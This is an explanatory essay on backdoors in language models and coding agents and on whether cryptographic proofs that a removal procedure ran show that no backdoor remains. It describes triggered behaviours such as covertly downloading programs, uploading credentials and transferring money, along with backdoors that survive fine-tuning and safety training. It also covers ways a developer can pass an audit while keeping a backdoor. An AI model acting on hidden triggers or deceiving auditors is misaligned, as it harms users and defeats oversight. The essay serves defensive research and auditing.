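# Proving that a backdoor-removal procedure ran and certifying that no backdoor remains

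## What are a backdoor, a removal procedure and a proof of training?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Companies that build products on a model somebody else trained inherit any backdoor that the trainer, or anyone who tampered with the training data, put into it. They can respond with a removal procedure, which is a fixed set of steps, such as further training, meant to disable backdoors whether or not anyone knows of them. A proof of training is a cryptographic method that lets a developer convince an outsider that a stated training computation took place, without revealing the data or the finished model. By combining the two, a developer can prove that it ran a removal procedure. It is a separate question whether such a proof also gives grounds to believe that the model is free of backdoors.

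### A backdoor in a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, usually called a harness, that lets the model read files, edit code and run commands on the user's machine. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in such agents. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the leftover to-do notes in a project, and one of the search results contains an odd marker string that nobody would type by accident. The model then issues an extra command that downloads and runs a program the attacker chose. The harness executes it like any other well-formed command, and the final reply to the user mentions only the to-do notes. Without the marker string, the agent does only what the user asked.

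Two numbers describe how well a backdoor like this works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour; Syros and colleagues reached rates of up to 96.2%. The false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model shows the same behaviour. An attacker wants the first high and the second close to zero. A low false triggering rate makes a backdoor hard to notice, because a tester who never happens upon the marker string sees a normal model. Good benchmark scores don't rule out a backdoor either. Some of the backdoored models that Syros and colleagues built scored higher than the clean baseline on standard tests, which would give a user a reason to prefer them.

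A trigger can be an ordinary feature of the input, which an auditor searching only for suspicious-looking strings would miss. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used triggers such as the name of a particular city, an internet address in a certain range, a request in French or Chinese, or a formal, bureaucratic tone. They attached these to behaviours including deleting a file, changing a bank password and transferring money, and any trigger could be paired with any behaviour.

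### Who might have planted it

The obvious suspect is the supplier of the base model, the model to which the developer applies the removal procedure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm, "Snoogle", to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on applications it has held back. But Snoogle can build in a backdoor that approves any application given a tiny change, say in the last digits of the requested amount, and then sell that change to customers as a service. Such a supplier controls the training data, the training method and even the random numbers used in training. A developer who takes an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, is in a weaker position than the bank, which could at least specify what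 it wanted. In the scenario of Huang and colleagues, the developer receives the weights and knows nothing about the trigger, the behaviour or how the attacker trained the model.

A data poisoner has far less control. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assume an attacker who adds examples containing a trigger to the training corpus but can neither see the rest of the corpus nor influence the training itself. That can be enough, since they note that earlier work implanted backdoors with relatively few poisoned examples. Attackers have many openings. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) points to the large, unverified datasets that developers train on and the small add-on modules, called adapters, that they use to customise models. The poisoner may also reach the data that the developer uses for the removal procedure, in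 which case the procedure itself introduces a new backdoor.

The third suspect is the developer itself. The company or one of its employees may want a way into its customers' systems. Cryptographers take this possibility for granted. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol designed to guard against a trainer who will cheat whenever it would benefit them.

The auditor's task depends on who is suspected of planting the backdoor. If the suspect is the supplier or a data poisoner, the developer and the auditor both want a clean model, and a proof that the removal procedure ran mainly guards against a developer who skips work and claims to have done it. The attacker may still have anticipated the procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if a defence adds random noise to inputs, an attacker who knows in advance what noise to expect can prepare a backdoor that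 survives it. If the suspect is the developer, the auditor's task is much harder. The developer knows its own trigger and usually chooses the procedure. It can try several procedures in private, pick one that leaves its backdoor intact, and then truthfully prove that it ran that one.

### Detecting, removing and neutralising

Dealing with backdoors involves at least three tasks, two of which are detection and removal. Detection means finding poisoned examples in the training data, triggers in incoming requests, or a backdoor in the finished model. Removal means permanently changing the model's weights. Kim and colleagues give a useful standard for success: the changed model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and should answer ordinary prompts as it did before.

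Run-time defences neutralise a backdoor while the model is running, without changing its weights. Some methods that Kim and colleagues describe compare the model's output with that of a trusted reference model and replace suspicious words as they appear. In the noise defence that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse, the operator adds slight noise to each input to try to destroy the trigger, and has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Anyone who copies the weights and runs them without the protective layer gets the backdoor back. A removal procedure may still consist of wrapping the model in such a layer, but the layer then has to count as part of the finished model, and any proof has to cover it.

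A developer can run a removal procedure on every base model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues argue for exploring this approach because their constructions include backdoors that no efficient test can find.

### The main families of removal procedure

The simplest removal procedure is clean fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on examples it believes are free of triggers, hoping to weaken the link between trigger and behaviour. The developer does not need to know the trigger. Refinements add a second goal to the training. One of them, BEEAR, searches for small changes to the model's internal representation of a prompt that cause unwanted responses, then trains the model to respond safely despite them.

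Pruning deletes parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. Projection adjusts the suspect weights instead of deleting them. Neither can remove a backdoor from parts of the model it doesn't edit. For example, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor in the embedding layer, the table that turns words into numbers. One pruning method and one projection method could not remove it because neither edited that table.

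A more targeted approach is to find the trigger first and then unlearn it. The developer can insert the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer as it would without the trigger. Kim and colleagues remove the backdoor without further training. They compare the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger, identify the direction in which the two differ, and edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity along that direction.

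One family of removal procedures installs a second backdoor to remove the first. The developer chooses a trigger and a response, trains the model to give that response to the trigger, and then trains it to ignore the trigger. The developer hopes this also removes the unknown backdoor. Huang and colleagues studied this procedure and distinguish several outcomes for the original backdoor. It may disappear, survive in full or in part, or change so that the attacker's trigger now produces the developer's response.

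Some of these families are easier to prove than others. A cryptographic proof needs a procedure specified as a definite computation, and clean fine-tuning on a given dataset for a given number of steps is easy to specify this way. Finding a trigger, however, may involve an analyst's hunches. In that case a proof can cover the later unlearning and perhaps an automated part of the search, but not the analyst's judgement.

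### Commitments and proofs

A commitment is a short value that a developer computes from a large body of data, such as a model's weights, and gives an auditor in place of the data. It works somewhat like a sealed envelope. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, name the two properties it must have. It must be binding, so that the developer cannot later substitute different data, and hiding, so that the auditor learns nothing about the data from the commitment.

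A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. The statement might be that the weights inside a certain envelope, applied to a certain input, produce a certain output. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the technique as proving the truth of a mathematical statement, so the statement must be precise enough to turn into arithmetic.

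Unlike textbook proofs, these proofs leave a small chance of error. Many of the systems rely on a protocol in which the verifier picks a random point from an enormous range of numbers and asks the prover a question about it. A lying prover can answer consistently at only a handful of those points. The soundness error is the probability that a cheating prover gets a false statement accepted, and designers make the range so large that this probability is negligible. A soundness error of one in a trillion would mean that forged proofs almost never pass, but it would not measure how often backdoors survive the procedure.

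*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a proof of training as a way for a party to prove that it correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, without revealing anything more about either. In the paper's system, the developer produces a new commitment to the weights after every training step, and a proof that all the steps so far were correct. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) had imagined the parties as an AI company and a government agency that agree beforehand on the structure of the network, the number of training steps and the learning rate. Such systems started with small networks, but by 2025 Liao and colleagues had reported experiments on language models with up to 13 billion parameters. These experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original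 weights unchanged.

Liang and colleagues also use "proof of training" in their title, but their protocol does not prove the training itself. They argue that proving every step would take too much computation for a large language model. Instead, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test inputs, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. Because the developer commits first, it cannot tune the model to the test. This kind of proof shows how the model performs on the chosen inputs, but not how the developer obtained the weights. A process proof, by contrast, is a cryptographic proof that a stated removal procedure turned one committed model into another.

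### One developer, one auditor, two claims

The rest of the argument uses one example. A developer downloads weights, W0, for a coding model like the one above from a third party. The developer runs a removal procedure, P, and obtains new weights, W1, which it wants to sell and keep secret. It has written P down in full, including the training data, the number of steps and the source of any random numbers. It commits to W0 and W1 and gives a process proof to an auditor, who may work for a regulator or a large customer. If W0 is public, the auditor can compute the commitment to W0 independently and confirm that the developer started from the model it named. The auditor checks the proof, and it passes.

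Two claims are now on the table:

1. P was applied to W0 and gave W1.
2. W1 has no backdoor.

The claim that the removal procedure ran concerns one very long but finite calculation. The claim that no backdoor remains is an absence claim about what W1 would do on every possible input, including marker strings that no defender has thought of. Syros and colleagues observe that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. A more modest absence claim would rule out only a stated class of backdoors, such as those triggered by a single short phrase.

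Either claim can be true without the other. The developer may run P exactly as specified and still produce an agent that downloads the attacker's program as soon as it reads the marker string. Or the developer may start with a base model that has no backdoor, skip P, and forge the evidence that P ran. To infer the second claim from the first, the auditor needs the further premise that P disables the kind of backdoor that W0 might contain.

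## What does a proof that a removal procedure ran establish?

A process proof establishes a mathematical relation between values that the developer has committed to. In the running example, the auditor holds commitments to the base weights W0, the finished weights W1, the training data D and the random seed r, together with a full public description of the removal procedure P. The developer proves this statement:

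> The prover knows W0, W1, D and r that open the four commitments, and W1 = P(W0, D, r).

Opening a commitment means producing the data inside it and the secret random number that sealed it. The developer has to prove that it knows an opening, because a proof that one exists would establish nothing. Sun and colleagues use Pedersen commitments. To compute one, the developer raises fixed public values to powers given by the weights, raises another public value to a secret random power, and multiplies the results together. For any set of weights, some choice of the random power would produce the same commitment, so openings that satisfy the equation always exist. Finding a second opening would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which no known method can do at these sizes on existing computers.

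The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) comes close to proving the full statement. It takes a hash of a public base model (a short fingerprint computed from its weights), a description of the training program and a commitment to the dataset. It produces a hash of the final model and a proof that links the two hashes. The description fixes the loss, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the number of epochs and batches, the numerical precision and the rule for choosing seeds. The proof shows that every batch came from the committed dataset and that every update followed from the one before.

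### What a dishonest prover gains from each gap

If nobody checks that the commitment to W0 matches the base model, the developer can train a backdoor into a copy of that model, present the result as W0, and run P with data that the copy already fits well. Such data produce small updates, so W1 stays close to the backdoored copy, and the proof passes. The auditor can prevent this by computing the commitment from the public weights. If the base model is secret, its supplier has to publish the commitment so that the developer is not the only source for it.

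The commitment to D stops the developer from swapping the data later, but it doesn't limit what D contains. A developer who wants to preserve a backdoor can fill D with examples that the model already answers perfectly, which teach it almost nothing. The developer can even include examples that pair a trigger with the backdoor behaviour. Since D stays secret, the auditor would accept a valid proof that the procedure ran, even though running it had installed a backdoor.

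Akgül and colleagues use a Merkle tree to tie more information to the data. The developer hashes each example together with a record of its source, its licence and the program that preprocessed it, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. To show that an example belongs to the dataset, the developer needs only the hashes along one path up the tree. For one of the paper's datasets, which has 200,000 examples, that is about 18 hashes. The developer can also prove that it respected quotas for categories such as languages or subjects. Each example belongs to one or more categories, and the proof covers the running total for each category without revealing which examples the developer used.

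These checks are only as reliable as the source labels. The proof shows that an example carries a certain label, but whoever wrote the label could have put it on a poisoned example. Someone the auditor trusts still has to inspect the data or supply it.

A developer who may choose the seed r can run the removal procedure P privately with many seeds, then publish a proof only for a run that leaves the backdoor in place. The seed typically decides the order of the examples and the starting values of any added matrices, so P may work with some seeds and fail with others. If each seed independently has a 1% chance of preserving the backdoor, a developer who tries 100 seeds has a 63% chance of finding one that does, and with 500 seeds the chance is above 99%.

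Akgül and colleagues offer a public mode, in which anyone can recompute the batches from a shared seed, and a private mode, which hides the batches. In private mode, the batches depend on a random value that the developer never reveals, so the auditor cannot tell whether the developer drew it once or many times. The seed has to come from a source outside the developer's control, after the developer has committed to everything else.

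P can leave the weights unchanged. If the learning rate is zero, W1 equals W0 and the statement being proved is still true. A tiny learning rate can have the same effect, because proof systems work with whole numbers and have to round. Akgül and colleagues keep 14 binary digits after the point by default, so the smallest difference they can represent is about 0.00006. If the system rounds every update to the nearest representable number, updates smaller than half that difference become zero, and a developer could prove that thousands of steps ran even though none of them changed the weights.

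The paper's defence is a manifest, a file that lists the data sources, the sampling rule, the optimizer settings and the permitted approximation errors. The developer hashes the manifest, a third party records the hash before training starts, and the proof system checks the constants in every step against the manifest. This detects a developer who declares one learning rate and uses another, but a useless learning rate passes if it was declared, so the auditor has to read the manifest and judge whether its settings are adequate.

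Because the system approximates some functions, it accepts each updated weight that lies within a set tolerance of the exact result. The developer therefore proves something closer to W1 ≈ P(W0, D, r) than to an exact equality. A cheating developer could push a weight in the same direction at every step and stay within the tolerance each time. With a tolerance of 0.00006, 3,000 steps would allow a drift of about 0.18, which is not small next to the typical weights of a language model. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee and that very tight ones require more computation for the proof.

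Finally, the developer can prove everything correctly about W1 and then ship a different model. It might train W1 further or, if P only trained an add-on, leave the add-on out and serve the original base model. A customer who receives the weights can hash them and compare the result with the published value, provided that value is a hash of the weights themselves. Akgül and colleagues describe their final value as such a hash in one place, but in another as the end of a chain that also includes the learning rate and batch record of every step. A customer could not recompute the chained version from the weights alone.

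Customers who only send requests to the developer's servers cannot hash the model's weights. They would need a separate proof that each answer came from W1. Sun and colleagues foresee this use for their system's committed models. Such proofs exist but are slow. Liao and colleagues cite one system that takes just under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a model with only 117 million parameters.

### How a developer proves a training step

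A training step has three parts. The forward pass computes the model's answers, the backward pass computes how each weight contributed to the error, and the update changes the weights. In zkDL, a system by Sun and colleagues, most of this is matrix arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, and the backward pass multiplies the errors by the same weights and inputs. The developer scales every number by 2^16 and rounds it, which turns the entire step into additions and multiplications of whole numbers.

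The auditor can check the matrix multiplications without repeating them. Each matrix defines a polynomial whose values on a grid of points are the entries of the matrix. If one matrix is the product of two others, their three polynomials satisfy an equation at every point, including those off the grid. The auditor picks a random point, and the two parties run the sumcheck protocol, which removes one variable per round until the claim concerns a single value of each polynomial. The developer then proves these values against its commitments. A wrong product almost certainly fails this check. The number of rounds grows slowly with matrix size. For matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 entries, the sum inside each product takes ten rounds.

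Neural networks also use operations other than addition and multiplication. The network in zkDL uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The developer commits to the binary digits of each number, including a sign digit, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1, that the digits represent the number, and that the output equals the number times (1 − sign digit). The sign digit also determines whether the error passes back through the ReLU.

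Since these commitments fix the values on both sides of every ReLU, the developer can check layers and steps in any order. Sun and colleagues use this to combine similar operations from many steps into one large proof. On their network of 10 million parameters, this cut the proving time from 49 seconds per step to under one second. They also prove soundness for networks in which ReLU is the only non-arithmetic operation, meaning that if the developer computes any operation incorrectly, the auditor accepts with only negligible probability.

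Proofs for language models need extra techniques to handle functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. VeriLoRA, which Liao and colleagues originally called zkLoRA, uses lookup tables for these functions. Both parties know a table of correct input and output pairs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table without revealing which pairs it used. To keep each table at about 65,000 entries, the system splits every softmax input into five pieces and looks up each piece separately. With LoRA, the proof of the update has to cover only the added matrices, but the forward and backward passes still run through the whole model.

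Akgül and colleagues also train only small added matrices. They fold the proofs of individual steps into one proof per epoch, then fold those into a single proof for the run.

| System | Model and step | Developer's time per step | Size of the evidence | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, Sun and colleagues | 10 million parameters, 64 examples | 0.86 s | 0.033 kB of proof and 8.7 kB of commitments per step | 0.19 s per step |
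| VeriLoRA, Liao and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, 1 example | 122 s for the proof, 156 s for commitments | 136 MB of commitments | 1.9 s |
| VeriLoRA, Liao and colleagues | 13 billion parameters (OPT), 1 example | 249 s for the proof, 554 s for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 s |
| Verifiable fine-tuning, Akgül and colleagues | added matrices of rank 8 or 16, texts of 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 s | 4 to 6 MB for the whole run | under 0.2 s for the whole run |

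The rows differ in model, hardware and batch size, so they do not rank the systems, but they give a sense of how long it would take to prove a removal procedure of 3,000 steps. The proof would take about 43 minutes at the zkDL rate, for a network far smaller than any coding model. It would take about four weeks on one graphics processor at the VeriLoRA rate for 13 billion parameters, with a single example in each step. The figures from Akgül and colleagues imply between 14 and 26 hours. Newer systems may be faster. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

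In return, the developer gets a very small soundness error. Liao and colleagues bound it by a sum of three terms. The first grows with the number of sumcheck rounds and the second with the number of table lookups, and both are divided by the size of the number range, about 2^254. Even with a trillion lookups, these two terms add up to less than one in 10^60. The third term is the chance that a cheater breaks the commitment scheme.

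### Replaying the run or trusting the machine

If these proofs take too much computation, an auditor can instead re-run parts of the training and compare results. *OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) describes such a system for companies that outsource their fine-tuning. The trainer saves the model's state at regular intervals and commits to the saved states. After that, a random draw selects the intervals that a committee will replay. Different graphics processors round differently, so even an honest replay never matches exactly. Su and colleagues therefore measure beforehand how much honest replays differ, add a safety margin, and reject any run whose gradients differ by more than that. To confirm that the delivered model is the one that was audited, they also check that it matches the last committed state and that every weight outside the trained part still equals the base model's.

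Su and colleagues' method adds only 14.3% to the computation of ordinary training. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one by a trainer who knew the rejection rule and tried to stay within it. They report this as an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, but the figure counts attacks on the audit, not responses to a trigger. The method saves computation but gives weaker guarantees. It aims to catch only deviations that show up in the gradients, it needs an honest majority on the committee, and it does not keep the data private when somebody disputes a run.

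In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the trainer keeps a signed log of every update, with fingerprints of the weights before and after, and a separate program replays about 1% of the updates. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long under this scheme. A deliberately scrambled program on the trainer's own machine produces the signatures, and the practical version of the scheme assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter that program. Random replay is also less likely to catch a trainer who needs only a few false updates. With replay alone, a 1% rate has a 1% chance of catching a single false update and a 95% chance of catching at least one of about 300. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the full system almost always detected data substitution at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

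Sun and colleagues point out that proof-of-learning, an older replay scheme, assumes a cheater who wants to use less computation than honest training would need. A developer who wants a backdoor in its product may be willing to use more, so the two kinds of cheating call for different defences.

Hardware attestation requires the auditor to trust the chip maker. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and signs a statement about which code it loaded. This is much faster than a cryptographic proof, but Su and colleagues note that the guarantee fails if an attacker breaks the isolation or learns secrets through side channels such as timing. Akgül and colleagues suggest combining the two, using the hardware to attest to the sampling program and the proof to cover the arithmetic.

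### A valid proof with the backdoor intact

A model with three weights, (1, -1, 10), can show how a backdoor can survive a removal procedure that was correctly proved to have run. The model multiplies each of the three numbers in a request by the corresponding weight, adds the results, and approves the request if the total is positive. The third number is 0 in every clean request, and the trigger changes it to 1. The model rejects the clean request (2, 5, 0) because the total is 2 - 5 = -3. Adding the trigger gives (2, 5, 1), which the model approves because the total is -3 + 10 = 7.

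Now the developer fine-tunes the model on clean data. Write s for the model's total, y for the correct answer and L(s, y) for the loss. The gradient on the third weight is

∂L/∂w3 = (∂L/∂s) × x3.

On clean data x3 is always 0, so the gradient for the third weight is exactly zero, regardless of the loss or how wrong the model's answers are. Training may change the other two weights, but the third stays at 10 after any number of steps, with any seed and any learning rate. The same is true with a more elaborate optimizer such as AdamW, which Akgül and colleagues use, because its running averages of past gradients and of their squares both stay at zero for this weight.

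AdamW does include one force that acts without a gradient. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed small fraction at each step, equal to the learning rate times a decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and the coefficient of 0.05 that Akgül and colleagues chose, the fraction is 1 part in 100,000. After 3,000 steps the third weight is

10 × (1 - 0.00001)^3000 ≈ 9.70.

The trigger now adds 9.70 to the total instead of 10, which is still more than enough. At this rate, the weight would take about 69,000 steps to fall by half.

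The developer in this example ran the procedure honestly. They started from the right base model, used clean data, drew the seed fairly, set an ordinary learning rate and shipped W1. The statement W1 = P(W0, D, r) is true and its proof is valid, but the backdoor works as well as it did before the procedure.

A different P would have removed the backdoor. The developer could have guessed the trigger and trained on the input (0, 0, 1) with 0 as the correct total. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, each step would have cut the third weight by a tenth, leaving it at about 0.05 after 50 steps. P could instead have deleted every weight that contributes nothing on clean data. That would have set the third weight to zero at once, without any knowledge of the trigger, but an attacker who expects this can hide the backdoor in weights that clean inputs also use. The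 auditor would run the same kind of check on any of these proofs, and could not tell from a pass whether the procedure had removed the backdoor.

The problem in the three-weight example doesn't disappear at scale. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors in neural networks persist under gradient descent. The example is still a limited guide to large models, where many inputs share the same weights. Fine-tuning such a model on clean data usually disturbs the weights that a backdoor depends on, so the backdoor may fade.

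Freezing parts of the model can produce a similar situation in practice. Akgül and colleagues freeze the embedding table in their experiments, and their proof checks that the frozen weights match the base model's. If a supplier had hidden a backdoor in that table, a valid proof would confirm that the developer had left the table unchanged. The later layers might still change enough to stop responding to the trigger, but clean data would not specifically train them to.

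### The missing premise

The missing premise is that P's removal rate is high enough for the purpose at hand. The removal rate is the probability that P, run with a fairly drawn seed on a base model containing a backdoor from the relevant class, disables that backdoor. The class must include every backdoor that W0 might plausibly contain. If the attacker could have known P in advance, that includes backdoors built to survive it.

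In the three-weight model, fine-tuning on clean data removes no backdoor that relies on an input the clean data never uses, however small the proof's soundness error. A proof that a procedure P ran cannot establish that P removes backdoors, because the proof covers one run on one base model, while that claim concerns P's effect on many possible backdoors. For most procedures, the available evidence about removal comes from experiments in which researchers plant their own backdoors, run the procedure and count how many survive.

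## How often do removal procedures remove the backdoor?

Ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to have backdoors, including models that inserted security flaws into code when a trigger was present. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL, in which a model earns rewards for good answers) and adversarial training (which uses prompts chosen to provoke the unwanted behaviour). According to Huang and colleagues, some backdoors persisted through all three, and adversarial training may have taught models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

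The RL experiments rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the models inserted flaws slightly more often after RL than before, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a side effect of the models becoming more capable.

Developers use safety training to improve a model's general behavior, so its failures to remove backdoors are only weak evidence about procedures designed for that purpose. Estimating how often those procedures succeed requires many trials with different planted backdoors. Many studies instead report the attack success rate (ASR) that remains in a few models, which measures how often a surviving backdoor works, not how many backdoors survive.

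### Overwriting one backdoor with another

Huang and colleagues ran enough trials to estimate a removal rate for language-model agents. They used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and gave it tools for everyday, banking and office tasks. In each trial they installed an original backdoor, then a second, defensive one, and then made the model unlearn the defensive one. They kept 115 trials after excluding 13 in which the two backdoors shared a trigger or behaviour, because a real defender could not knowingly copy either from the original.

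The defensive backdoor failed to install in 15 of these. In the other 100 trials, installing it had the following effects on the original backdoor, before any unlearning:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Trials |
|---|---|
| Erased: the trigger produced the attacker's action less than 5% of the time | 56 |
| Rerouted: the attacker's action had stopped, but the model still recognised the trigger | 19 |
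| Partly preserved: the backdoor still worked some of the time | 10 |
| Persistent: the trigger produced the attacker's action at least half the time | 15 |

The researchers had trained the models to write a fixed phrase, such as "Trigger subnet detected!", before acting, so they could measure whether a model recognized the trigger separately from whether it acted on it.

The removal rate depends on which of these outcomes count as removal. If stopping the attacker's action is enough, the defensive fine-tuning succeeded in 75 of 100 trials. Kim and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which the trigger should make no difference. By that standard, the rate is at most 56%, and probably lower, because the original trigger still set off the defensive backdoor's action in some of the "erased" trials. It did so at least half the time in 8 of the 19 rerouted trials. A defender can limit the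 damage by choosing a harmless defensive action, but the defensive actions in these experiments came from the same list as the attacks and included transferring money.

The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. Triggers of the same type shared a recognition phrase, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the defensive training overwrote the link between that phrase and the action. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger's type cannot deliberately match it. An attacker could also build a backdoor without a recognition phrase, for which the pattern might not hold.

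Two backdoors with the same trigger and behaviour can also differ in how well they survive defensive fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 54% to 77% after the fine-tuning, and reinstalled them in fresh models using training examples written by a different AI model. Both versions had an initial ASR of 100%, but the same fine-tuning erased four of the five new ones. The experiment was small, but it suggests that an auditor could not predict whether a backdoor would survive from its trigger, behaviour and initial ASR alone.

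Unlearning the defensive backdoor removed most of what remained. In one version of this step, the developer trains the model to carry out the user's task normally when the defensive trigger appears. Afterwards, the original backdoor's ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other version, the developer trains the model to say that it has seen the trigger, decline the malicious instruction and continue with the task. This brought the original backdoor's ASR below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

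These runs included a disproportionate number of original backdoors that had not survived the defensive fine-tuning, so the results probably overstate how well unlearning works on backdoors that did survive it. Combining these results with the 56% would therefore not give a valid overall removal rate.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once, since only one needs to survive. When Huang and colleagues put two to four backdoors in the same model, defensive fine-tuning erased them in only 28 of 78 cases (36%). If each of four backdoors had an independent 36% chance of erasure, fine-tuning would erase all four less than 2% of the time. The true figure may be higher because the outcomes within one model are probably not independent.

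Unlearning helped here too. After the defender unlearned the defensive backdoor, the original backdoors had an attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the researchers told the defender one of the original triggers, and unlearning that backdoor brought the others' success rate below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. The failures were concentrated in certain models and triggers. Unlearning a backdoor triggered by a range of internet addresses had the least effect on the others, and in one model a backdoor that transferred money in response to French still worked every time.

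All of these experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, and one set of agent tasks, and the researchers did not design the backdoors to resist removal. The 56% is therefore an estimate for ordinary backdoors of the types they planted in that model.

### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves behind

A developer who trains a downloaded model for its own purposes may weaken a backdoor without trying to. Zhan and colleagues measured this effect in coding agents much like the one in the running example. A comment in a source file triggered the backdoor, which made the agent run a command that uploaded a file of credentials to the attacker's server. They installed the backdoor in three models and trained each for 3,000 steps on clean examples of successful programming work. Then they trained the models with RL to fix software bugs.

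They tested each model on 100 partly completed tasks, placing the trigger at a random point in the agent's work or at the first point where it could appear. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at each stage.

| Model size | Random point, before training | Random point, after fine-tuning | Random point, after RL | First point, after fine-tuning | First point, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
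| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Fine-tuning greatly weakened the backdoor but left it active in all three models. RL then changed the results at random points by at most one task in 100. The rewards depended on the agent's bug fixes and the training tasks did not contain the trigger, so nothing in this stage directly penalised the upload. The rise from 6% to 12% in the largest model is six more tasks, and Zhan and colleagues have not established its cause or whether it would happen again.

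The attack success rate (ASR) a tester measures depends on where the trigger is placed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ASR after fine-tuning was 20% with the trigger at random points, but a tester who tried only the first possible point would have measured 2%.

Whether fine-tuning removed these backdoors also depends on the threshold. If removal means an ASR below 10% at random points, fine-tuning succeeded in two of the three models. With a threshold of 5%, as in the experiments on defensive backdoors, it succeeded in none.

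Even a low ASR may be enough for an attacker who can repeat the trigger. If the comment appears in ten places and each has an independent 7% chance of causing an upload, the chance of at least one upload is 52%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 89%. The chances may not be independent in practice, but an agent working through a large project could easily encounter the same comment many times.

More fine-tuning can reduce the attack success rate further, but the rate fluctuated during training, and continuing with the same data did not eliminate the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model. Backdoors that Zhan and colleagues had hardened in advance survived the same training far more often.

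Backdoors that enter a model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, can survive the usual later stages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters still produced the attacker's command after those stages. It did so at least once in 32 attempts on about 92% of prompts with one type of trigger, and on 10% to 14% of prompts with another.

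### Different results for different backdoors

One experiment shows directly how a procedure can remove some classes of backdoor and leave others working. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models from three families, each with as many as eight backdoors. Every backdoor they planted used a sequence of three unusual words as its trigger. The backdoors fell into four classes:

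- switching the output to French or German
- describing a positive or a negative situation
- writing entirely in upper case or lower case
- writing a fixed sentence, either "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"

The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the other triggers. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the two backdoors that changed the case of the text also suppressed the French backdoor, but unlearning the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged.

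The backdoors triggered by the two fixed sentences were much harder to remove indirectly. Their average ASR stayed near 100% when Bouger and colleagues unlearned backdoors from the other classes, and this class stood apart in all the models they studied. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism in the model, so the changes that disable other backdoors do not affect enough of it. They have not confirmed this explanation.

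They also trained a control model for the same 20 steps on about 84 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text without any triggers, which did not reduce the ASR of any of the backdoors. The coding agents lost most of their ASR during clean fine-tuning, but those runs had 3,000 steps and used data from the same kind of task as the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning therefore has no single removal rate, even for language models. A developer has to state the data, the learning rate and the number of steps before anyone can measure one.

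A developer who already knows the trigger can do better. Kim and colleagues report that their weight-editing method achieved an ASR of 0% on backdoors that insert malicious code, and the lowest average ASR of the defences they compared. They also found that the activity associated with the backdoor overlapped with the activity that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and that removing the backdoor activity without protecting the refusal activity made the model more willing to give harmful answers. The developer in the running example doesn't know the trigger, so it could use this method only after finding the trigger with another method.

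### The record with image classifiers

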